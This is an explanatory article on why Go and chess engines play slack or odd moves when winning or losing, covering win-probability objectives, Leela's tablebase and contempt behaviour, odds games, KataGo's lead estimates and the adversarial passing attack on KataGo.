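Afterwards Hassabis gave reporters only the general principle behind AlphaGo's play and didn't name any moves that had given points away. The narrow result alone doesn't show that AlphaGo made such moves. When every point on the board belongs to one side or the other and komi is 7.5, each point that changes hands shifts the margin by two, so White can win by 0.5, 2.5 or 4.5 points, and so on, but never by 1.5. One slack move that loses a single point is therefore enough to turn a 2.5-point win into a half-point win. But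 a game that is close throughout can end the same way. Telling the two apart would require an estimate of the expected margin before the endgame, which AlphaGo didn't calculate. A later engine that estimates the score could supply one, but it would reflect that engine's evaluation of the position.

### AlphaGo against itself

After the Ke Jie match, DeepMind published 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself. Redmond discussed many of them in a series of videos. He often found that the winning side led by a point or two about twenty moves before the end, then played enough inferior moves to win by only half a point, but never enough to lose. Redmond attributed this to the win being certain by that stage and AlphaGo having no reason to maximize the margin.

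One viewer of the series observed that these late moves gave up points without reducing the risk. Of the two mechanisms, this points to indifference. Self-play also removes some of the complications of the games against people. Both sides are equally strong and make the same kinds of mistakes, so the actual opponent matches the one assumed in the value network's estimates.

This evidence is limited because it relies on a viewer's recollection of a professional's commentary, with no count of how many games contained such moves or how many points they lost. A professional can also miss a danger that AlphaGo detected, although this is less likely with twenty moves left than in the middle of the game.

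Games against people provide more examples. In their 2019 preprint, Morandin and colleagues point to two suboptimal endgame moves, 210 and 214, in a game from *Invisible*, Antti Törmänen's 2017 book on AlphaGo's games. They say that many of the book's games that didn't end by resignation contain similar moves, and they attribute all of these moves to indifference.

### The blind assessment of Leela Zero and SAI

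These examples were all hand-picked. In July 2019 the developers of SAI set out to measure how common such moves are. Morandin, Amato and colleagues describe the experiment in the 2020 conference version of *SAI*. AlphaGo wasn't publicly available, so they used Leela Zero, which follows the design of AlphaGo Zero and considers only the chance of winning. They compared it with a SAI network set to aim for a high score.

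Both engines played 200 games as White on a 9 by 9 board against the same opponent, an early SAI network that was stronger than a strong amateur but below professional level. Leela Zero won all 200 games and SAI won 194. The researchers drew 20 of each engine's wins at random, shuffled the 40 games and removed the names. Two strong amateurs, ranked 4-dan and 3-dan, then independently estimated the final score of each game, marked which estimates they considered reliable, and judged whether the winner had played any suboptimal moves.

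| | Leela Zero | SAI |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against the weaker network | 200 of 200 | 194 of 200 |
| Games assessed | 20 | 20 |
| Mean winning margin | 6.3 points | 16.0 points |
| Mean margin where both assessors called their score reliable | 6.0 points | 15.0 points |
| Games without suboptimal moves | 11 (55%) | 18 (90%) |

The assessors' scores differed by 1.53 points on average, and by only 0.8 in the 32 games that both marked as reliable. A difference of nearly ten points between the engines is far larger than that, and Morandin and colleagues give a p-value below 0.001 for it. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the engines did not really differ.)

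The count of suboptimal moves is less certain. Morandin and colleagues report a p-value of 0.013 from a chi-squared test, which is an approximation. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives about 0.03 for the same counts. The difference of 35 percentage points between the engines has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 60 points. Leela Zero played suboptimal moves in 9 of 20 games, which is compatible with a true share between about a quarter and two-thirds. The test is therefore good evidence that the engines differed, but gives only a rough idea of how much.

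It also depends on the judgment of two amateurs, who could easily have missed subtle losses or marked a good move as bad because the engines were much stronger than they were. The paper reports their agreement on the scores but not on the suboptimal moves. Even with the engines' names hidden, an assessor who knew what the experiment was about could have guessed which engine had won by a large margin.

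Leela Zero and SAI are separately trained networks, so they differ in more than their objective. Another SAI experiment avoids this problem by changing only how the same networks choose their moves. Three strong SAI networks played White against the same weak opponent. They won by an average of 7.5 points when they maximized only their winning probability, and by 24.2 when they aimed for points whenever that probability was above 50%. Their win rate fell from 97.2% to 95.5%. SAI estimated these scores, so this comparison doesn't depend on the human assessors. The 7.5 points are close to Leela Zero's 6.3, which suggests that the objective explains much of the gap in the blind test.

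Leela Zero made more suboptimal moves in the blind test than the SAI network but was clearly stronger, winning 359 of 400 games in direct play. The assessors found no suboptimal move in 11 of Leela Zero's 20 games, so an engine that ignores the margin can still play many games that look normal to a strong amateur. Every assessed game was a win against a weaker opponent, so the test covers slack moves but not desperate ones. It also doesn't separate risk preference from indifference to the margin, because the assessors didn't record whether the lost points had made the position safer.

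A position from Hex better separates indifference from risk preference. In Hex each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, and the game has no score. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) describes a position in which AlphaZero had a winning move available but, in most of 100 runs of the search, gave a higher probability to a move that delayed the win by a turn. The slower move couldn't have been safer, so risk preference doesn't explain the choice. If the search valued both moves as certain wins, the policy network's probabilities would have decided between them, which would also explain why the result was fairly consistent from run to run.

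## Does the same thing happen in chess, where no points are counted?

Chess has no points margin, but an engine can still waste time and material. A slack move in chess may delay an available checkmate or give back a piece in a won position. It may also be a needless underpromotion, which turns a pawn that reaches the far end of the board into a rook, bishop or knight when a queen would do. The best-known examples come from Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine that began as an adaptation of the Go engine Leela Zero and, like AlphaZero, learned chess from the results of its own games.

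### Won games that drag on

In testing for a Chess.com engine championship, Leela beat the engine Chiron after sacrificing queens for no obvious reason and promoting one pawn to a rook and another to a knight. In *The Day Leela Changed Computer Chess*, Rensch asked whether an AI can learn to troll, and chess forums still call this kind of play "trolling". In *Theory*, the Chess.com user SmurfOnSteroids gave a more practical explanation, that having fewer pieces on the board makes mate simpler and reduces the risk of stalemate, a draw when the player to move isn't in check but has no legal move. People do the same in fast games. That would be a risk preference, but it explains promoting to a rook better than promoting to a knight, because a knight makes mating harder.

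Leela Chess Zero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (2018) describes a different cause. A tablebase lists the result of perfect play from every position with few enough pieces. Version 0.17 of Leela could look up whether a position was won, drawn or lost, but only straight after a capture or a pawn move. In a position with seven pieces and a 99% winning probability, Leela might give up a piece to reach a six-piece position that the tablebase listed as won, and that therefore counted as 100%. It then had to find the win by itself, in a position that could be much harder. It was not rare for such games to end in a draw or a loss.

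The search acted on a difference of one percentage point, so this isn't indifference. The fault is in comparing the 99%, which is an estimate for Leela's own play, with the 100%, which is true only for a player who makes no mistakes afterwards. The developers planned to use this version in the Chess.com championship, so the same fault may have caused some of the moves against Chiron.

Users kept complaining about aimless endgames, in other engines as well as Leela. A contributor to the forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* recalled that a version of Komodo with Monte Carlo tree search had the same problem, and that its developers blamed the combination of tree search and tablebases. Another contributor, MOBMAT, pointed out that finding any winning line is a different task from finding the shortest one, and that only finding a win matters in a tournament game with little time left.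 This is fair as long as the engine still wins. In *Endgame analysis*, a user advised against a newer series of Leela networks because, with many ways to win, the engine didn't look for the best one and could fail to win at all. These are impressions, not backed by a count of games, but they point to a risk that a Go engine doesn't face in the same form, because a chess player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

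### Counting pawns

According to the same user, Stockfish finds the quickest win. Its handwritten evaluation from those years counted material, so winning another pawn raised the score about as much when Stockfish was ten pawns ahead as when the game was even. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) criticizes the pawn scale for this. A player one pawn behind can usually still avoid losing, and a player two behind has mostly lost, but going from ten behind to eleven makes no difference.

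The pawn scale is a poor forecast of the result, but it is more useful for finishing a won game, because even an eleventh pawn of advantage raises the score. An engine that keeps taking material soon leaves its opponent with nothing to defend with. Leela's value is close to its maximum long before that, so moves that make progress score almost the same as moves that don't.

Leela does report its evaluations in pawns, since the standard protocol for chess programs requires it, but these come from a conversion. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020), the formula in that version was

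centipawns = 90 × tan(1.5637541897 × q)

where *q* is the value from −1 to +1 and a centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.89 pawns, 0.99 becomes about 40 pawns, and 1 becomes about 128. An evaluation of +40 therefore says nothing about how many pieces Leela is ahead.

### The moves-left head

Version 0.25, released in May 2020, also added support for a moves-left head, an extra neural network output that predicts how many moves remain in the game. This let the engine tell a quick win from a slow one, which the developers hoped would shorten wins and reduce "shuffling", or moving pieces back and forth without progress.

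The prediction enters the choice of move as a small bonus on top of the value and the exploration term. Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* describes the settings, which amount to

bonus = (slope × moves saved, at most 0.03 either way) × (1.65 × |Q| − 0.65 × Q²)

The bonus applies only when Q is above 0.80 or below −0.80, and the last bracket is close to 1 when the result is nearly certain. Leela Chess Zero used a slope of 0.0027 in the final of season 24 of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). Suppose two moves both have a value of 0.99, but one makes the game ten moves shorter than expected and the other ten moves longer. At that slope, the quick move gets a bonus of 0.027 and the slow one a penalty of the same size, so their values become 1.017 and 0.963.

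It can also favor a move with a slightly lower value. If the quick move had a value of only 0.95, its total would be 0.977, still higher than the slow move's. The engine would be giving up two percentage points of winning probability to save twenty moves. The cap of 0.03 limits how much it can give up this way.

In a lost position the sign reverses, and the bonus goes to moves that prolong the game. This gives the losing side a way to choose between moves when they all have a value near −1, but the longest defense may be one that the opponent can beat without thinking.

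The developers were slow to switch the feature on. Leela Chess Zero's *lc0 v0.26.0-rc1* came with a network that had the new head, but the default threshold was 1.0, which Q cannot exceed, so the bonus never applied. The same version began to move immediately after finding a forced mate. The notes for version 0.25 include no measurements of game length or playing strength. The TCEC settings show that the developers trusted the bonus in a championship match, but a test with the bonus on and off would be stronger evidence.

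### Wins, draws and losses

Until July 2019, Leela's networks returned a single value in which a draw counted as half a win. Newer networks return separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. In an example of the engine's output from Leela Chess Zero, these are 39.5%, 32.4% and 28.1%, which gives an expected score of 0.557 if a draw counts as half a win. A position with an 11.4% chance of winning, an 88.6% chance of a draw and no risk of losing has the same expected score.

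In game 53 of the TCEC season 17 final, Stockfish's evaluation was 0.0 from move 22 on, while Leela put the probability of a draw below 50% until about move 50. In game 71, Leela gave a draw a high probability from early on. Both games were drawn.

Stockfish has since tied its evaluation to winning chances. VandeVondele (2022), in *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815*, rescaled the engine's output so that an advantage of 100 centipawns means a 50% probability of winning. The material on the board no longer determines the number, partly because Stockfish now evaluates positions with a small neural network. Stockfish's *WDL model* originally set the scale at move 32 of games the engine played against itself. A newer fit, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), bases the scale on the material left on the board and uses 109 million positions from about two million games. A position previously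 scored +0.78 now gets roughly +1.00.

The new fit also gives the spread of the curve, about 0.2 on this scale. With a logistic curve, that works out as follows for a position with 58 of the 78 points of material that the two sides start with (a pawn counts 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9):

| Stockfish's evaluation | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% |
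| +0.5 | 7.5% | 92.4% | 0.1% |
| +1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | below 0.01% |
| +2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | below 0.01% |

The Stockfish FAQ likewise explains that an evaluation of 0.0 means equal chances, but also a draw nearly 100% of the time. Between players this accurate, the chance of winning rises from even at +1 to near certainty at +2, and hardly changes beyond +3.

But the rescaling applies only to the output. Inside the search, Stockfish still compares the original numbers, so it chooses +11 over +10 even though both mean a certain win. The evaluation shown to the user now reflects winning chances, but the engine still doesn't maximize win probability. Leela switched to the same convention in July 2023, which made the two engines' evaluations comparable.

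### Contempt

An engine that estimates separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss can treat draws differently depending on the opponent. Leela's developers first tried a draw score, a setting that makes a draw worth more or less than half a point. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023), the setting affected the choice of openings less than they had hoped.

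Version 0.30 added contempt, a setting that makes an engine avoid draws against weaker opponents. The user enters the difference in Elo, the rating scale on which a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%. Leela then adjusts the network's three probabilities to what they would be against an opponent of that strength. Here is an invented example:

| | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score |
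|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe move | 4% | 94% | 2% | 0.51 |
| Risky move, equal opponent | 30% | 36% | 34% | 0.48 |
| Risky move, weaker opponent | 42% | 34% | 24% | 0.59 |

Against an equal opponent, Leela plays the safe move. With contempt, it assumes a weaker opponent. The figures for the safe move hardly change, because that move leaves a weaker player few chances to make a mistake, but the risky move's expected score rises to 0.59, making it the better choice. Leela maximizes its expected score in both cases.

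Making draws worth less also leads the engine to choose the risky move. If a draw counts 0.4 instead of 0.5, the safe move is worth 0.42 and the risky one 0.44. The engine then plays the risky move even when the opponent is just as strong, and on average it scores 0.03 points less per game. Contempt causes a similar drop in score only if the rating difference it uses is wrong.

### Playing on without a queen

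A lost position is a harder test of an engine's assumptions about its opponent than a drawish one. At piece odds, the stronger player starts without a knight, a rook or even the queen. Joshi (2025) notes in *Search-contempt* that before 2023 even the top engines couldn't consistently beat players rated above 2000 at these odds, although they were far stronger than any human in normal chess.

The grandmaster and chess programmer Larry Kaufman uses a position discussed in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024) to explain the difficulty. Black is losing and can either give up a rook or play a king move that allows a hidden mating combination. Both moves lose against perfect play, but Kaufman considers the king move better because even a grandmaster might miss the combination, while giving up the rook is like resigning.

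Contempt made Leela prefer such moves. Sadler, a grandmaster who followed the early matches, found that creating and maintaining tension mattered much more in odds games than playing the best moves. The engine often had to make its position even worse, for example by sacrificing a couple of pawns when it was already missing a piece. The bell-curve model predicts this trade for the side that is behind. In its first three months, the knight-odds bot played over 1,800 games against people on Lichess. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated its strength in rapid chess at about 2630 on the scale used by FIDE, the international chess federation.

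Contempt had limits because it changed the probabilities but not the network behind them, which had learned only from normal chess. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that play got worse quickly as more pieces were missing. Without its bishops, Leela played as if they were still on the board and neglected its pawn weaknesses.

The developers therefore trained networks specially for odds. As Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, describes, they started from an existing network and continued its training on knight-odds games between the version with contempt and an engine that imitated strong human players. A commenter in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* identifies the imitators as Maia networks, which predict human moves, and adds that Leela doesn't consult them during its search. What it has learned about human mistakes is in its own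 network. (KataGo also trains for handicap games.)

Longer searches improved Leela's play at odds only up to a point, and then made it worse. With more trials, the search found the opponent's best replies, so it came to assume a top engine as the opponent instead of a fallible human. Joshi's remedy is to search normally at the opponent's turns for a set number of trials and then freeze each reply's share of the trials. If 60% have gone to the right answer and 40% to a mistake, all later trials keep to that ratio, however bad the mistake turns out to be. At Leela's own turns, the search continues to improve. In an even game between equals, including wrong replies in the average causes errors, but here those replies represent the mistakes that a weaker opponent can be expected to make.

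Joshi tested both searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with frozen replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

Against people online, the change was worth about 150 Elo points.

The results against grandmasters come from Marcogio9, Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), and two Leela Chess Zero project posts by Kaufman, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Times are minutes per player plus seconds added per move.

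| Reported | Leela plays without | Opponent | Time | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15+10 | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| July 2025 | Queen | Hikaru Nakamura | Bullet | Match drawn |
| July 2025 | Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| July 2025 | Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3+2 | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| December 2025 | Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly 3+2 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
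| March 2026 | Queen, for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3+1 | Lost 14–20 |

The December figures may include Nakamura's games at rook odds. The queen-for-knight challenge offered $300 for a winning score. Only Xiong made one, and he had a losing record on the first day. Leela often played for closed positions, where its opponents struggled to make progress without giving material back. Their wins took more than 70 moves on average.

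The short time limits help Leela a great deal. When 17 players with an average rating of around 2170 met it at rook odds in Jerusalem, with 90 minutes each, it won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. The Leela Chess Zero project puts that performance at 2321, compared with 2909 in blitz. Even so, the humans who won had to play very precisely, and all of them scored at least 97% for accuracy in Lichess's computer analysis.

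Forum users disagreed about how much of this depends on human weakness. One wrote that the bot plays the trickiest move rather than the strongest, and that this probably works less well against engines. Kaufman replied that avoiding even exchanges is right against any opponent, because a side with 8 units of material against 9 is better off than one with 4 against 5. In the project's tests against programs trained on human games, the odds bots did far better than normal engines did. Kaufman expected a smaller but still clear advantage against traditional engines.

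The assumed opponent can also be too strong. Leela's odds networks evaluate positions as if the opponent were good enough to score 50% despite the handicap, so when the opening goes badly, the engine often allows a draw by repetition. If its expected score against that opponent is 0.4, a draw is an improvement, even though its expected score against a weaker player may be 0.8. In Jerusalem, weaker players accepted these draws and stronger ones played on, which partly explains why Leela's performance rating was higher against the titled players. In the thread about Nakamura's matches, a player rated 2082 on Lichess posted three draws at rook odds. In each game, White kept the position closed and moved a knight or the king back and forth until the moves repeated. The longest game lasted 125 moves.

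## Are these moves mistakes, and how can anyone tell?

Whether a move is a mistake depends on the goal. If only winning counts, slack play is easy to justify. Under perfect play, all moves that keep a win are equally good. When players can make mistakes, giving up points for safety can also be right, as in the bell-curve example, where a player gives up 4 points to halve the spread.

This defense works only if the move really keeps the win or really makes it safer. The engine has just an estimate to go by, which can differ from the true chance of winning, meaning the share of games that the engine would win from that position against its actual opponent. Slack moves can then fall into four groups:

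| What the move does | Example | Is it a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the true chance of winning | Connecting a weak group at a cost of 4 points | No |
| Leaves the true chance as it was | Taking one point instead of three when 10.5 points ahead | Not if only the win counts |
| Looks safe only because the estimate is wrong | Giving up points in a game that is closer than the engine's estimate | Yes, even if only the win counts |
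| Fails a purpose that the reward leaves out | Showing a student the one-point move as the best one | Yes, for that purpose |

The groups overlap, since a move that is harmless in a tournament can be a bad example in a lesson. *SAI a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues) lists three drawbacks of engines that know only the chance of winning at a komi of 7.5. These engines choose inferior moves when ahead, people can't use them at a komi of 6.5, and they play handicap games badly. The goal in a handicap game is still to win, but an engine trained on even games between equals has learned little about winning from so far behind.

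### When slack costs games

A large margin protects against misjudgment. Suppose White estimates a lead of 10.5 points and gives up 8 of them in seemingly safe moves. White then expects to win by 2.5. But if White has overlooked a black move worth 4 points, it loses by 1.5, whereas with the original lead it would still have won by 6.5. If that happens in one game out of fifty, slack play lowers White's win rate by 2 percentage points.

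An engine that learns from its own results partly accounts for the risk of oversights. Its training games include losses caused by them, so its value network should rate a 2.5-point lead lower than a 10.5-point lead. But the network's ratings don't reflect the risk of errors that were absent from its training games, such as those a different komi can cause.

The difference between a komi of 6.5 and 7.5 matters more than it seems, because Black's lead on the board is almost always odd under area scoring. A 7-point lead wins at 6.5 but loses at 7.5. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Wu, Wu et al., 2017) describes a network that estimates a separate winning probability for each of 41 komi values. (This Taiwanese group doesn't include KataGo's author, David Wu.) In one sample position, the network gave Black a 42.4% chance of winning at both 5.5 and 6.5, but only 34.0% at 7.5.

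Few games between people would have a different winner if the komi were changed to 7.5. Wu and colleagues found that 0.78% of 10,000 internet server games with a komi of 6.5 ended in a half-point win for Black, the only result that the change would reverse. With a komi of 0.5, which is usual in handicap games, the change would reverse 5.33% of results. Most programs with value networks therefore used 7.5 for all games, whatever the actual komi.

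These rates may be too low for engines, because an engine that gives up surplus points ends up close to the threshold more often than a person does. Althofer tried Monte Carlo search in games where both sides could win by their own rules, as if Black took the komi to be 5.5 and White took it to be 7.5. He reported that both sides "won" rather often, but gave no counts. That result is expected if each side stops gaining points once it has enough.

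Zen's developers had trained its value network for Chinese rules, which use area scoring, and a komi of 7.5, but the World Go Championship in March 2017 used Japanese rules and a komi of 6.5. AlphaGo avoided this mismatch because its matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol used Chinese rules. On March 21, Zen played White and lost to the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. In *Zen lost to Mi Yu Ting*, Morawiecki (2017) told the computer-go mailing list that Zen had estimated its chance of winning at 84% during the endgame, when it was already clearly two or three points behind. Hideki Kato, a Zen developer, replied that the team had known about the mismatch but had put off correcting it because such close games seemed very unlikely.

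The mismatch probably explains only part of that 84%. Changing the komi by one point reverses only half-point results, so a deficit of two or three points loses at either value. *World Go Championship 2017* records that Mi won by resignation after 283 moves, so there is no final count to check the deficit against. Zen may also have passed up bigger moves earlier because it already seemed to be winning, but confirming this would require its estimates for those moves.

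The next day the team set the komi to 5.5 in Zen's random games. Wu and colleagues explain that combining these games with a value network for a komi of 7.5 made Zen play roughly as if the komi were 6.5. Kato reported that this seemed to work, but Zen lost again, to Park Junghwan. Morawiecki suspected the komi again because Zen had started giving points away in the endgame while ahead.

Kato blamed Zen's strange move 234 on the seki it had misjudged. When he gave Zen the same position from scratch, with two minutes to think, it always chose a normal move. In the game, Zen had a much larger search tree. Kato guessed that a deep line in this tree led to the seki, which Zen wrongly evaluated as a sure win. If so, Zen gave up points for a line that wasn't actually safe.

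### Passing too early

A stranger example of a move that only looked safe involved KataGo. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023, first posted in 2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues froze a KataGo network and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. During its search, the adversary took its opponent's replies from the KataGo network instead of its own. Training the adversary used 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

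The adversary surrounds a small corner and scatters some weak stones across the rest of the board, which it leaves to KataGo. KataGo estimates that it is winning and passes. The adversary passes too, which ends the game. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, empty areas that border both colors count for neither side, so the scattered stones cancel most of KataGo's territory and the adversary wins with its corner.

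The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, which plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players, but it loses to human amateurs. Its developers concede on their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, that KataGo's high estimate of its own winning chances was right in a way, since KataGo could easily have captured most of the adversary's scattered stones.

Many Go players thought the result came from a mismatch of scoring rules. Two human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead, remove them, and count a win for KataGo. In the discussion thread *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais*, one commenter argued that KataGo had learned to play by human rules and lost only on a technicality.

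Wang and colleagues reject this explanation. They had switched off KataGo's options for human-like passing, and KataGo had trained on several rule sets, with the current one given to the network as an input. The rule set used in these games was at least as common in training as any other, although KataGo's author estimated its share at between a few percent and 20%, depending on which differences count. These rules remove some dead stones automatically, but only inside territory whose surrounding stones the opponent couldn't capture even with unlimited moves in a row. KataGo's stones in these games weren't that secure. Several commenters withdrew the objection after checking this.

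Others blamed indifference to extra points, arguing that KataGo captures only as many stones as it needs to win and so never learned to capture the rest. They thought a stronger preference for points would have protected it. Another commenter replied that this explanation fails under either kind of rule. If the rules remove dead stones, capturing them gains no points, and if the rules leave them on the board, KataGo is losing and has to capture them to win. This reply seems right, because the points KataGo gave up by passing decided the game, so even an engine that maximizes only its chance of winning had reason to take them.

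The more likely cause is an error in the network's estimate. In training, scattered enemy stones inside a large territory probably rarely made passing dangerous, so the network learned the usual case and missed the exception. The argument about rules is still partly right, since KataGo had seen few positions where this rule mattered.

A short search usually corrects the error. The program tries two passes in a row and scores the result as a loss. Wang and colleagues' adversary still won 88% of games when KataGo used 8 trials per move, but only by simulating KataGo's whole search. With a simulation that used less computation, it won 15%. According to a commenter in the thread, KataGo's author couldn't reproduce the passing when KataGo used even a tiny amount of search. The difference may come from the KataGo version, the researchers' changes to the code or a bug in the program for running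 matches.

The success of search doesn't show which explanation is correct. The program applies the chosen rules at the end of a simulated game regardless of what the network has learned, so search would help in either case.

As a defense, Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing until its only legal moves were inside its own completely secure territory. The modified version won 461 of 1,000 games against the original with 2,048 trials per move, so it was slightly weaker at most. But forcing it to play on, even for points it already seemed to have, created a new weakness in seki, where the right move can be to pass. In one position, the original KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the modified version has to play into the seki and loses by 25.5.

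Since version 1.8.1, KataGo has also had a "friendly passing" option, which lets it pass after its opponent without capturing dead stones first. This is off by default under Tromp-Taylor rules. Version 1.12.4 made the search better at distinguishing rules that require players to capture dead stones from rules that don't. It also fixed a bug in which two passes in a row could keep the search from correcting a bad estimate. KataGo's developers made these changes because of odd behavior in recent versions, and they don't mention the attack in their notes.

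The passing attack was easy to stop. A later attack by the same group captures a large ring of KataGo's stones and works even against long searches. The group could still adapt this attack after KataGo's author added such positions to the training.

### Percentages and points

These cases involve whole games, but people who review a game usually want to judge single moves. They can check how much a move changes the engine's estimate of either the winning probability or the score. The two measures can give very different results.

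Take two bad moves, one that loses 2 points compared with the best move and one that loses 6. With the bell-curve model and a spread of 8 points, they have these effects in an even position and in one where the player is 24 points ahead:

| | Even position | 24 points ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Winning probability after the best move | 50.0% | 99.87% |
| After the move that loses 2 points | 40.1% | 99.70% |
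| After the move that loses 6 points | 22.7% | 98.78% |
| Loss from the 2-point mistake | 9.9 percentage points | 0.16 |
| Loss from the 6-point mistake | 27.3 percentage points | 1.1 |

Measured by winning probability, the small mistake in the even game is nine times as bad as the big mistake in the won game. This is the right comparison for judging which move put the win at risk. It is less useful for finding endgame mistakes, because differences as small as 0.16 percentage points are too small to distinguish from errors in the estimates.

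The effect of a mistake on the winning chance also depends on the stage of the game. If the spread is 2 points instead of 8, as it might be near the end, the 2-point mistake in an even position lowers the winning chance by 34 percentage points instead of 10. For this reason Gomoto, in *Score mean versus probability*, prefers KataGo's point estimates for studying. Gomoto reviews games with the percentages off and turns them on only to compare variations with Leela Zero and ELF, which estimate only winning chances.

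Measuring mistakes in points can penalize the move most likely to win. The move that gives up 4 points to halve the spread of possible final scores, for example, counts as a 4-point mistake. A slack move by a leading engine is suspicious if it loses points without raising the engine's estimated chance of winning, but checking both measures still won't expose a danger that the engine has misjudged.

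### The average score and the lead

Measuring a loss in points requires an estimate of who leads and by how much. Early versions of KataGo reported the average final score they predicted if the engine played the game out against itself. This average can differ from the lead because the side that is behind will give up points for a chance to win.

David Wu explained in the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?* (2019) that KataGo's average score can differ from the number of points that would make the game even. Suppose KataGo can choose a quiet move that loses by about 4 points or a complicated move that usually loses by much more but sometimes wins. It chooses the complicated move, and over 100 games against itself it loses by 20 points on average. It therefore reports a deficit of 20, although 4 extra points would make the game even.

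This also distorts the size of mistakes. Say the game was even until the player made an endgame mistake worth 4 points. The average score falls from 0 to −20, so the mistake looks five times as big as it is. The other 16 points come from gambles that the player hasn't made yet and would make only because of the mistake.

Passing on the first move is a good test because the number of points it loses is roughly known. If the fair komi is 7, a player who passes goes from moving first to moving second and should lose about 14 points. KataGo's estimate was 20. Wu attributed the extra 6 points to the risks the trailing side would take during the rest of the game.

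The average score can underestimate or overestimate the lead. Slack moves by the leading side make the average margin smaller, while failed gambles by the trailing side make it larger. Wu found that training runs differed slightly in how aggressively they played, and that these differences added up over a game. In a later test run, the average score underestimated the lead.

Another contributor to the thread suggested measuring a mistake by how much it changes the komi at which KataGo rates the game as even. Wu used the same idea to define the lead as the number of points one player would have to give the other to make the game fair. Raising the komi by one point changes the lead by exactly one point, which isn't generally true of the average score. Wu expected that training the network to predict the lead would make self-play several percent less efficient.

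KataGo's release notes *Bigger board sizes (just for fun)* show that the change came with version 1.3 in January 2020. The new networks estimate the lead, which KataGo shows instead of the average score. A bug in the first version could make leads of more than about 70 points look much smaller, but developers fixed it for later networks within days. Wu kept using the average score to calculate KataGo's utility, so the lead that users see isn't the number that influences its moves.

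KataGo's lead estimate can still include points lost in a planned gamble. If a risky move is likely soon, the search averages in positions where that move has already lost points. In Wu's example, KataGo would then show −20 again. The network's estimate no longer includes losses from gambles likely much later in the game, which had caused most of the bias in the opening.

Neither the lead nor the winning probability measures how hard a position is for people to play. TelegraphGo, a strong amateur, points out in the same discussion that engines are much more confident than people about invading the opponent's area. A move that an engine rates as safe may be a poor choice for the person reviewing the game.

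### KataGo against perfect play

All these measures rely on an engine's estimates, but in some endgames a program can calculate the right answer. *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compares KataGo with an exact solver for endgames made up of separate local fights. The solver works out the value of each fight and combines these values to find the best move on the whole board.

They started with 22 problems from *Mathematical Go*, a 1994 book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. White moves first in each and wins by half a point with perfect play, so a single mistake can lose the game. They also used versions of the same problems with safe stones separating the fights. For a larger test, they took positions from games that the solver played perfectly from nine of these problems, and smaller endgames made from parts of problem C.11. KataGo ran with a strong network and a weak one, and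 they averaged five runs. The table gives the share of positions in which KataGo chose a correct move:

| Test set | Positions | Weak network, 100 trials | Strong network, no search | Strong network, 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfect games | 126 | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Parts of C.11 | 371 | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

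The two larger sets are easier. Many of their positions have four to ten winning moves, whereas the original problems have only one or two. There are also fewer fights as a game goes on.

Husna and Müller then had KataGo play against the solver, using the strong network and 500 trials per move. KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of the games that started from the perfect-game positions, and in all the games from parts of C.11. The 90.8% is roughly consistent with the 98.3% for single moves, although the searches were of different lengths. An engine that finds a correct move 98.3% of the time will make six such decisions in a row without a mistake about 90% of the time.

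The solver also shows how KataGo chooses among winning moves. In many positions, one move makes a larger local gain than any other on the board. With 100 trials, the strong network chose such a move in 85.0% of the relevant perfect-game positions and a winning move in 97.6%. In the parts of C.11, the figures were 73.8% and 100%. Husna and Müller take this to mean that KataGo learns to find any winning move more than it learns small differences in value.

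This doesn't show that KataGo was giving points away, although it resembles slack play. In the perfect games, White can win by at most half a point against correct replies, so every winning move leads to the same score. The larger local move would gain more only if Black made a mistake later.

Losing one point in these endgames also loses the game, so KataGo's failures there don't come from ignoring the margin either. It had particular trouble with long corridors, which are narrow strips of territory whose moves have similar values. It often preferred a simple capture worth slightly less. In problem C.3, only one move wins. KataGo gave every move less than a 40% chance of winning, and after about 25,600 trials, it spent nearly all the rest on a losing move.

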